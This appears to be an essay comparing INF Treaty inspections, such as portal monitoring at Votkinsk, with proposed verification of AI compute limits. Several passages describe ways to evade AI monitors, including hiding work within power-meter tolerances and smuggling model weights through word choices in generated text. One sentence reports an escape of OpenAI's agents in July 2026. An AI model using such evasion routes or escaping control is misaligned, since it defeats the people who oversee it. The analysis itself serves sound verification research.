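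Each side's proposals for thorough inspection would also have burdened the other side more. The Americans wanted access to suspect sites that either government owned or operated. This would have covered nearly every factory in the Soviet Union, where the state owned industry, but not the private companies that built American missiles. The Soviets demanded access to private plants too, and to American bases abroad, a worldwide network that the Soviet Union could not match.

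American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), part of an oral history of American diplomacy, one official recalled that his team kept imagining new ways for the Soviets to cheat and then new inspections to catch them, and could not settle on a proposal. Colonel Robert Linhard, who handled the treaty for the National Security Council, called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, because the rules the Americans were writing would have let Soviet inspectors demand to visit the Kellogg's factory.

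Time reported in the late summer of 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal for inspections on 24 hours' notice because "they feared the Soviets might agree". Some hard-liners had liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse. The secrets at stake included stealth technology, advanced radar and the industrial processes used to make weapons. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspection at all, according to an article that Coe and Vaynman cite. In late August American negotiators withdrew the demand for wide-ranging challenge inspections. Conservatives protested, among them Senator Orrin Hatch, who was usually a close ally of the White House.

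The administration gave a different reason for the retreat. In July Gorbachev had accepted the "double global zero", the elimination of both longer-range and shorter-range INF missiles worldwide. Until then, each side had expected to keep 100 warheads on longer-range missiles. American officials argued that a complete ban would be much easier to check.

A total ban was easier to verify than a limit. If the Soviet Union could keep 33 SS-20s, a missile on a road in Siberia might be legal, and an analyst would have to know the total to prove a violation, whereas if it could keep none, a single photograph would be enough. A total ban also allowed the two sides to prohibit production and test flights, which they couldn't do while both still had missiles to maintain. Without test flights, a government could not be sure that missiles it had hidden years earlier would still work.

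Coe and Vaynman's model suggests the opposite, since a limit of zero makes hidden weapons more valuable. But the two countries kept roughly 24,000 warheads on their longer-range weapons, and a few secret SS-20s would have added little to a force of that size. Bohlen and colleagues call these remaining weapons "strategic insurance" and think they left both sides free to give up a whole class of missiles.

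The total ban therefore explains why less inspection might be enough, but not why American agencies were so eager for less. The administration's own arms control agency wrote in its history that officials weighed the benefit of visiting suspect sites against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive facilities and private property, and decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that the closer a government tries to get to complete certainty about the other side, the more it risks its own unrelated secrets.

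### What the treaty allowed

The final treaty let inspectors into declared sites on both sides. Harahan counts 130 Soviet missile sites and related facilities in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and 31 American ones in the United States and five countries of western Europe. From July 1, 1988, each side had 60 days to send teams of ten to check the other's declarations. Later teams watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, or made short-notice inspections. In the first full year, the two countries together had the right to make more than 340 inspections, compared with the five that all 35 signatories made under the Stockholm Document in 1987.

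Much of the negotiation concerned what inspectors could do once they arrived. Soviet negotiators at first assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles their hosts showed them, but the Americans wanted the right to look for others. The two sides agreed that inspectors could examine any structure or object at the site large enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages (the sections that burn one after another in flight) or its launcher. This rule let inspectors search for hidden missiles while protecting many secrets, because they could not open anything too small to hold these items, such as a filing cabinet. Hosts received only a few hours' notice of which site a team would visit, and they couldn't cancel an inspection once it had started.

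Destroying the missiles raised similar questions about information. The Soviet Union wanted to destroy some by launching them. The Americans objected that the flights would produce test data, which could help keep a secret force reliable. The two sides eventually agreed that each could launch up to 100 missiles in the first six months, if the missiles transmitted only safety information. Crews could also burn missile stages on the ground, but without measuring instruments attached.

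Under the treaty, inspectors could visit declared sites but had no right to search an undeclared forest or warehouse. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could have hidden some missiles in such places. The American government judged that it would probably catch any cheating large enough to matter, though it could not rule out every violation.

In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which employed the American inspectors and escorted the Soviet ones. Early estimates suggested it would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Its first director was Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been a military attaché in Moscow. The United States had insisted on inspection, but it also built protection against inspectors into the agency from the beginning. One of Lajoie's three deputies, chosen by the director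 of the FBI, was responsible for counterintelligence.

### The missile inside the missile

In October 1987, two months before the signing, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 was almost indistinguishable from that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. This could have prevented the treaty. The same plant, at Votkinsk in Russia, had assembled both missiles. Missiles left the plant inside canisters, so American inspectors needed to be sure that the Soviets weren't sneaking out an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

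This was a severe case of colocated secrets. Inspectors who examined the contents of every canister would learn a great deal about one of the best Soviet long-range missiles, but without inspecting the plant they could not tell whether it was still making SS-20s. The United States would not have wanted Soviet inspectors to examine every missile leaving one of its own plants either.

By then the Americans had decided that a total ban made permanent monitoring of factories unnecessary. Soviet negotiators revived the idea and offered to let American inspectors watch the gates at Votkinsk. In return, Soviet inspectors would watch a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II and still made stages for other missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for three to thirteen years. This was called portal monitoring because the inspectors controlled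 the exits and did not enter the plant.

At Votkinsk the inspectors worked in shifts around the clock, patrolling a 4.7-kilometer perimeter and checking every truck and railcar that left, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, a chapter of Harahan's history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Any railcar carrying a missile longer than an agreed length had to pass through a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. The SS-20 and the SS-25 had second stages of different sizes, so the machine could tell them apart by measuring the second stage's length and diameter. It was not supposed to show anything else.

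The inspectors could also open the end of eight canisters a year and measure the stages inside. A hypothetical example shows why the X-ray machine mattered. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and five were hidden SS-20s, inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. A machine that scanned all 80 would find the SS-20s unless someone had fooled it.

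The inspectors arrived in July 1988, but the CargoScan machine did not begin working until the end of March 1990, after a dispute over whether it was ready. The Soviet side complained that it captured images several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published later in *The Moscow Times*, calls the quarrel the "Votkinsk missile crisis" and describes a Soviet missile leaving the plant during the disagreement. According to another chapter posted by the Federation of American Scientists, technical experts from both sides then changed the equipment and procedures to meet the Soviet concerns without stopping the machine from doing its job.

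Portal monitoring could still reveal the number of permitted missiles, which Coe and Vaynman list among the secrets that inspection of Soviet plants might expose. Inspectors who check every missile leaving a plant can also count them, so the Americans could work out how many SS-25s Votkinsk was producing. Moscow evidently accepted this. It also agreed to open the roofs of SS-25 garages up to six times a year, when the Americans asked, and to bring the missiles outside so that the Americans could check by satellite that none of them was an SS-20. Portal monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that had taken over the work.

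### Why Moscow agreed

Coe and Vaynman argue that Soviet leaders accepted inspection because they came to believe it would do less harm than they had thought. Several Soviet agencies reviewed the question and concluded that earlier fears had been exaggerated. Political leaders came to believe that the armed forces were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoir that the opposition to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspectors might embarrass the generals without helping the United States win a war, and they might help Gorbachev find out what his own military was doing.

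The distinction between embarrassment and danger is less clear. Khrushchev had also wanted to hide Soviet weakness from inspectors, for military reasons. But by 1986 the Soviet Union had thousands of long-range warheads, so an American officer who saw a badly run division in East Germany would not have learned how to defeat the Soviet Union in a nuclear war. It was therefore reasonable on military grounds to reassess this secrecy, whatever the political leaders thought of their generals.

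The American X-ray machine probably did little to cause the reassessment. Coe and Vaynman argue that the new technology helped persuade Soviet negotiators that the risks were low. But the Politburo had accepted inspection of military exercises in August 1986, and Gorbachev had offered Shultz sweeping inspections in April 1987. The Votkinsk problem, which the machine made it possible to solve, came into the open only that October, after Moscow had already accepted inspectors.

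The decision to ban all the missiles also came too late to explain the Soviet change on inspection. In April 1987 Soviet negotiators were still planning to keep 100 warheads in Asia. The ban did make it safer to go through with inspection. In 1959 Moscow had proposed disarmament before inspection. The INF Treaty reversed that order, but only briefly. Soviet officials gave the Americans the location of every SS-20 base, and the missiles there were eliminated within three years.

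The American government preferred to explain Soviet acceptance of inspectors by Western pressure. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited American persistence and NATO's unity, though it had taken part in the negotiations and so had an interest in that conclusion. Bohlen and colleagues also think that the Soviets gave up all their INF missiles because they feared the American ones more. They appear to have worried especially that the Pershing II could reach Moscow within minutes. This helps to explain why Moscow wanted a treaty, and because Washington would not sign one without verification, a government that wanted it badly enough would accept inspectors. However, the American missiles had been arriving since 1983 without softening the Soviet position on inspection, and they had nothing to do with the exercises covered by the Stockholm Document.

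Gorbachev best explains the treaty's timing. Bohlen and colleagues argue that he needed a calmer relationship with the West to reform the Soviet economy, and doubt that his predecessors would have made the same concessions. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, sent him a memorandum recommending that he separate the missile treaty from the other talks. Yakovlev's main argument was that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He implied that the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* calls it hugely unequal, although Soviet leaders still considered it in the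 national interest.

Gorbachev's politics and the new estimate of the risks are hard to separate, because the same few men were responsible for both in the same months. Gorbachev wanted a treaty, so he had good reason to ask whether his generals' fears were justified, and perhaps to welcome the answer that they were not. If the review had found that inspectors could cripple Soviet defenses, he might have wanted the treaty just as much and still refused to admit inspectors. Pressure from the American missiles made an agreement more valuable, and the total ban and the X-ray machine made it easier to complete.

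Both governments still treated these missiles as a matter of national security when they let the inspectors in. In the spring of 1987, a spy scandal at the American embassy in Moscow led the Senate to urge Shultz not to travel there, though the case turned out to rest on false confessions. In August, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of massacring civilians in Afghanistan and trying to impose a failed system on other countries, the same week that his negotiators eased their demands for inspection. Senior Soviet officers resented losing new missiles. A government can therefore treat a weapon as a threat to the nation and still accept inspectors.

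The Soviet government was becoming less hostile to the West as it changed its mind about inspection, so its change of position is limited evidence against the view that security framing blocks inspection. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new position on verification became a symbol of growing trust. A softening of the framing explains the American change less well. Reagan's public distrust of Moscow hardly changed between March and August 1987, yet in those months his government went from demanding access to any suspect site to limiting it, once Soviet inspectors seemed likely to come.

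## What inspectors of AI would need to see and what else they would learn

American inspectors in the Soviet Union looked for missiles of known length and diameter, but inspectors checking a limit on AI would look for a kind of computation, in buildings where the same machines do many other jobs. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have identified two properties that affect how hard a technology is to inspect. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors who look closely will also see a great deal that the agreement doesn't cover.

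Daley borrows one of their comparisons, between a missile silo, which stays in one place and does one job, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The factory around the fermenter may also contain valuable commercial processes. Nuclear power is a mixed case. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites alone can't check it. But an inspector inside the plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why many states have admitted inspectors.

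Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to have both of biotechnology's problems and doubted that states could control it by treaty. Daley is slightly more hopeful about the computing behind the most advanced models, which he places between silos and biotechnology. That computing takes thousands of chips, which need a lot of power and cooling and which only a few companies can make. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs.

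These views differ partly because they concern different limits. The purpose of a military AI system lies in its software, which an outsider can't see. A compute threshold ignores purpose, so an inspector needs to know only how much computation went into training a model, not whether it will steer drones or answer customers' emails. That removes much of the distinguishability problem, though inspectors still have to tell a large training run from the other work the same chips do, mainly answering users' requests (inference). A threshold does not address the problem of integration.

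### Daley's reference case

In Daley's example, the United States and China declare their large training runs and allow monitoring of them. The arrangement depends on records kept inside each country. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep these records in tamper-evident form. A joint technical secretariat would check narrow reports based on them and request site access if it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond.

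A state could cheat by understating the size of a declared run, by hiding an undeclared run in a data center the other side knows about, or by training in a data center the other side doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to catch these: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone. They also expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work.

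Daley lists other things the secretariat would learn from the same evidence, including how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable industrial process.

### Finding the chips

A verifier has to know where the chips are before it can check what they are doing. Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission because the cooling equipment is visible from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size of the smallest data center that can be found this way. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square meters. An automated classifier by Joshua Clymer detected every data center above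 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all of the smaller ones.

The first three columns of this table come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last two show how long each site would take to reach two possible thresholds if every chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without stopping. The lower threshold, 10²⁴ operations, comes from the strictest outright ban among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

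| Chips at the hidden site | Power | What an observer sees outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary cooling units | 32 years | 116 days |

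At a threshold of 10²⁶, satellites can detect roughly the sites that matter. At 10²⁴, chips in a single shipping container could exceed the threshold in four months without looking unusual. As algorithms improve, any agreement will probably have to lower its threshold, which would make satellites less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might manage to hide a site of 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

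Electricity records could help a verifier identify data centers, which use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills do too, and the verifier would need the utility companies to hand over their records.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because better training methods increasingly allow several small data centers to train one model together, and because the chips come from a very narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data center, but this would miss chips already sold. Using public sources, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million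 of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in 28 hours.

Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector walking through a data center would also see its layout, cabling, suppliers and security guards.

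Some of that exposure is avoidable if the chips report their locations. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the chip's location to a general area. The secret key needs better protection than current chips offer, because anyone who extracted it could fake the replies from somewhere else.

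Whichever method they use, verifiers will learn roughly how many chips the other state has and where they are. This evidence of compliance is sensitive, as a list of military bases is, because it shows how much computing power the state could mobilize in a crisis.

### Accounting for the work

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it can subtract the computing the operator reports from the total the chips could have done, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which can supply 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, and the operator submits a register of jobs that accounts for 23 million. The remaining million chip-hours amount to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far too few to break a limit of 10²⁶. If the register is accurate, the verifier has proof that the operator kept to the limit without seeing any model.

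The register would still disclose some sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of summary reports may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Monthly totals would reveal less than daily ones but would be harder to check.

Scher and Thiergart favor a physical restriction that avoids some of this checking. The chips in a large training run adjust one model together, so they constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly exchange text with them. An operator could split a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and would never see any code.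 Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The restriction suits only data centers that the operator is willing to stop using for large training runs, and it will work less well as researchers find ways to train with less communication.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes another simple check, a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work. The weakness is that the puzzles run on hardware the suspected cheater controls.

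A power meter avoids that weakness, because the verifier can attach its own meter to the supply cable. But the energy that one operation uses depends on the voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the operator chooses. Suppose a data center can do 100 units of work in a day, and each unit uses between 1 and 2 units of energy. If the operator declares 50 units of work, any energy total between 50 and 100 is consistent with the declaration. A dishonest operator can do the declared work with only 50 units of energy, then use another 50 for 50 units of hidden work while the machines are supposedly idle.

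Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a less precise format that runs faster. It is an upper limit, but a cheating schedule they tested hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

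The meter is much more useful when the verifier knows more. If the operator declares the number format and the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the range of energy that innocent work could use narrows. In the most restricted case, the share of work that could be hidden falls to 0.059. If the same figure held for a data center with 100,000 chips, the verifier still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to that of 5,900 chips, which could pass 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months. Even this requires the operator to let the verifier check much of its work, so the meter can't replace more intrusive methods. Sensors close to the chips could also reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out the design of an AI model from the magnetic field around the chip running it.

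Rerunning samples of the declared work gives stronger evidence. An operator can save snapshots of a model's weights during training. The verifier picks a stretch between two snapshots at random, retrains from the earlier one on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the later one. Whoever runs this check needs the weights, the training data and the code, which are the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would run it in a data center that both countries trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved problem, along with catching operators who design fake data and code to pass the test.

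Chips could also produce the records. In a process called attestation, a chip with the right security features takes a hash of the program it loads, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with a secret key. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually offer the clearest view of what chips are doing. However, both countries would have to trust the same chip. Chinese officials, who have already objected to controls on American chips, would wonder whether an American design reports more than agreed, while American officials would worry that Chinese engineers had tampered with a chip they had held for years.

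*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that avoids this problem. It sits where data enters and leaves a data center, hashes everything that passes, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator an identical copy of what the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is getting out. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the data behind it to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the verifier. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handles.

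Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in only a few months. It relies on physical monitoring to ensure that the data center has no other cable or radio link. Because the device monitors traffic at the data center's boundary, it can make the results of an undeclared run hard to export but can't stop the run itself.

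Timing matters for all these checks. If a verifier discovers a forbidden run only after the operator has finished training and copied the model, the verifier has, in Daley's terms, received information but not a warning. Daley therefore wants attestation during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

### Keeping military computing elsewhere

Any of these methods would be safer for the host if the building contained no other secrets. A government could put its declared training runs in civilian data centers, well away from military and intelligence computing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a draft agreement that would go further by gathering AI chips into monitored facilities.

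But a state that separates its military computing still has to decide whether the agreement covers that computing. Including it would bring inspectors to the sites the state most wants to protect, while excluding it would make those sites the obvious places to hide a training run. One compromise would exempt only military sites below a certain size. By the figures in the table, a site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. This rule wouldn't satisfy an army that wanted far more chips, and several exempt sites could still cooperate on one run.

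Some military chips could also be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose this as a last resort when other checks leave doubt, because a verifier can confirm that a machine is off much more easily than what it is computing. Inspectors would also learn little about current operations from a machine that is off, but the host would lose its computing power.

### Model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so its owner will want to keep inspectors well away from the weights. A compute threshold helps because verifiers can do most of the checking without testing the model. They come close to the weights only when they re-run training or need to confirm which model a company is using. Confirming this becomes important if an agreement also requires companies to test their models before release, since a company could submit a harmless model for testing and release a different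 one.

To catch this, the verifier can compare a hash of the tested model's weights with a hash of the weights in use. Matching hashes show that the weights are the same without revealing them. But the verifier also needs to know that the second hash came from the model that is answering users. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, protected parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden from both. Nvidia sells chips with a version of this, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government.

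Attestation can prove that a particular program ran correctly, but the verifier still has to know what that program does, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so attestation is also limited when the code is secret. A zero-knowledge proof seems to solve this problem, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a color-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that he cannot tell apart. He hides them behind his back, sometimes swaps them, and asks a friend whether he did. If she were guessing, the chance of her being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be confident that the balls are different colors, but he still doesn't know which one is red. Researchers have applied the same idea to nuclear warheads, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes methods for confirming that two objects are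 the same without revealing their design.

A company could in theory use such a proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without disclosing the weights. But a proof that some code is safe doesn't show that the company is running that code. Kimpson and colleagues report that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of this kind with little computation. Speed is another obstacle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical limits on checking some computations that consult an outside source much faster than redoing them, even when privacy doesn't matter.

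Governments and companies could also make model weights harder to steal by keeping all the copies in a few monitored places. Scher and Thiergart point out that this would help verifiers too, because they can't monitor how people use a model if copies of it could be anywhere. Secrecy and verification would conflict, though, if a rival's inspectors asked to see the security arrangements.

An operator could smuggle a model's weights out of a monitored data center by hiding them in the text the model produces. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and those choices can encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even when a verifier checks the output by running the model again, about a tenth of a bit could still get through with each token, the unit of text that a model produces. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity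 could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This channel would close if a model always gave exactly the same output under the same conditions. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software meant to make such consistent output possible on a large scale.

Model weights can be stolen even without inspections. In September 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop cybercrime syndicates. If a rival's spies can steal a model over the internet, admitting inspectors exposes less than it seems to. Better security would make the remaining secrets more valuable, and could make their owners less willing to risk them on inspection.

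### Research

Research is the hardest of these assets to inspect without giving it away, because its most valuable results may fit into a few sentences. Verifiers would be interested in research partly because the staff would know about any secret training run. Running thousands of chips takes many people, and an employee could report a violation that no sensor had caught. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Governments can't plan on a defection like the one in Iraq, where a senior defector did more than the inspectors to reveal a hidden weapons program.

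An interview can also reveal far more than whether an illegal training run took place. A foreign officer who asks an engineer about last month's computing can also ask about a new training method, or try to recruit her. The host could limit the questions to an agreed list and send an official to listen, but an engineer is unlikely to admit in front of that official that her government is cheating. Baker and colleagues propose narrowly scoped, confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would reveal less unrelated information but would also prevent the host from checking what its employees had said.

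Verifiers also have a reason to want to know about training methods. If a laboratory discovers a way to train equally capable models with half the computation, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has to fall to 5 × 10²⁵ to keep its original effect. The other government can't know this unless it learns that the method exists, and if it learns how the method works, it can use it. An agreement limited to counting operations would protect the method, but the threshold would gradually stop restricting what both sides wanted it to restrict. Inspectors could instead test finished models for dangerous abilities, but they would then need access to the models.

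An AI system could examine secret code and report only its conclusions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a version in which a language model works inside a trusted execution environment, reads a company's files, answers the verifier's questions and signs the answers. The verifier never sees the files, and a limit on the number of questions prevents it from reconstructing them piece by piece. In tests that included code deliberately made to break the stated requirements, the system distinguished it from compliant code.

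Limiting the number of questions controls how much information is revealed better than it controls how valuable that information is. A hundred yes-or-no answers carry at most 100 bits, far less than a terabyte of weights. But one answer could reveal whether the laboratory uses a particular training method, which might be what the rival wants to know. Both governments would have to agree on the questions as well as their number.

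They would also have to agree on the AI inspector. *Agentic Witnessing* acknowledges that the audit is only as good as the model performing it. The host could write code that misleads the model, and the verifier could supply a model secretly trained to pass on extra information. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI inspector could be very useful for complicated questions, but only if the technology develops favorably. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 will probably make governments more reluctant to let a rival's agent read their code.

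### The feedback loop

Daley argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. A government worries about what its rival might infer from compliance data, so it supplies less. The rival then becomes less certain that the government is complying and asks for more access, which makes the government more worried about espionage. Domestic opponents of the agreement can speed up this cycle by citing any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

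In his view, AI makes the problem harder because it improves the analysis of whatever data the inspectors collect. A rival could combine routine reports on chip use with satellite pictures, job advertisements and equipment purchase records to work out when a new model is due. It could also keep the data and analyze it again in five years with better systems. The host therefore has to consider the worst that anyone might ever infer, and a better monitoring system can reduce the chance of an agreement.

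The loop could end. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state needs only enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, and more access adds nothing after that. In 1987, American negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union might have hidden some missiles outside the declared sites. A government that wants an agreement can decide that it has enough proof, as Daley recognizes when he calls adequate verification a political settlement. But an AI threshold would be harder to settle than a missile ban, because falling computation requirements and new ways to divide a training run would keep reopening the question of how much access is enough.

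Daley wants designers of an agreement to aim for what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they see. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed comes close for one kind of data, because the operator can see every hash that the verifier receives. A power meter also collects little data, but inspectors can't verify much from its readings without further disclosure.

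Filtering a whole verification system is much harder. Reports that are harmless on their own may be revealing when combined, so Daley wants experts to test for leaks under repeated questions and in combination with other data. He notes that recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that the same methods can work across an entire agreement against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter couldn't stop that state from combining what it legitimately received with what its spies found.

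### Whether AI could have its own Votkinsk

The X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile plant is an attractive precedent for showing inspectors only what they need to see, since it could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without revealing much else. A network device at the edge of a data center similarly lets inspectors check what leaves, and both methods depend on inspectors making sure that there is no other exit.

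The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the inspectors are looking for. The Soviet Union couldn't make an SS-20 narrower to get it past the X-ray machine, but an engineer can use new software to change the number format, schedule or apparent purpose of a computation. No single item leaving a data center breaks a compute threshold, because the compute adds up over weeks and perhaps over several sites. A missile was useless as a weapon until it left the factory, while a model can do research or plan cyberattacks for its owner from inside the data center where it was trained. Slow connections between groups of chips may be more like the X-ray machine, because they also separate forbidden from permitted activity by a physical property that the host can't easily disguise.

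Votkinsk also shows that agreeing on a simple filter can take a long time. The American inspectors waited more than a year and a half for the X-ray machine to start working, while a large AI training run can be over in a few months. Daley recommends that experts from both countries begin testing monitoring equipment together, in short rounds that they can revise, before their governments negotiate a treaty. The scientists who developed the verification system for the nuclear test ban also worked this way, but took two decades.

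## Whether the framing or the secrets themselves block inspection

Nobody has yet built a monitoring system that would show Chinese inspectors in an American data center only whether the Americans were keeping to a limit. Until one exists, the inspectors would probably learn things that China could use, whatever American leaders had said about China. People disagree about how much the security framing adds to states' refusal of inspection. Some critics blame the language of an AI race for much of it. Others argue that governments will get inspectors into data centers only if they treat AI as a security threat. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the framing hardly matters, because states refuse inspection when they have real secrets to lose to a real enemy.

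If the security framing blocks inspection, a government that softens its language should become more willing to admit inspectors, even if its facilities and secrets stay the same. If the secrets block it, governments should refuse inspectors even for technologies they discuss calmly, and admit them wherever a visit would reveal little. Real cases rarely separate the two explanations cleanly, because leaders who talk about enemies usually have real ones.

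### Blaming the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early about the rhetoric of an AI race. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article argues that American technology companies have used the story of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation, though it accepts that some of their leaders sincerely believe the story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would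 "let China take the lead on AI".

The story could also undermine cooperation abroad by misleading Washington about what Beijing wants. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. It does not mention artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most kinds of mental work as well as people. An American official who believes China is rushing to build an all-powerful system will expect it to cheat on any cap on training, while one who thinks China mostly wants more productive factories might accept much less inspection.

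The story also makes it harder to propose cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

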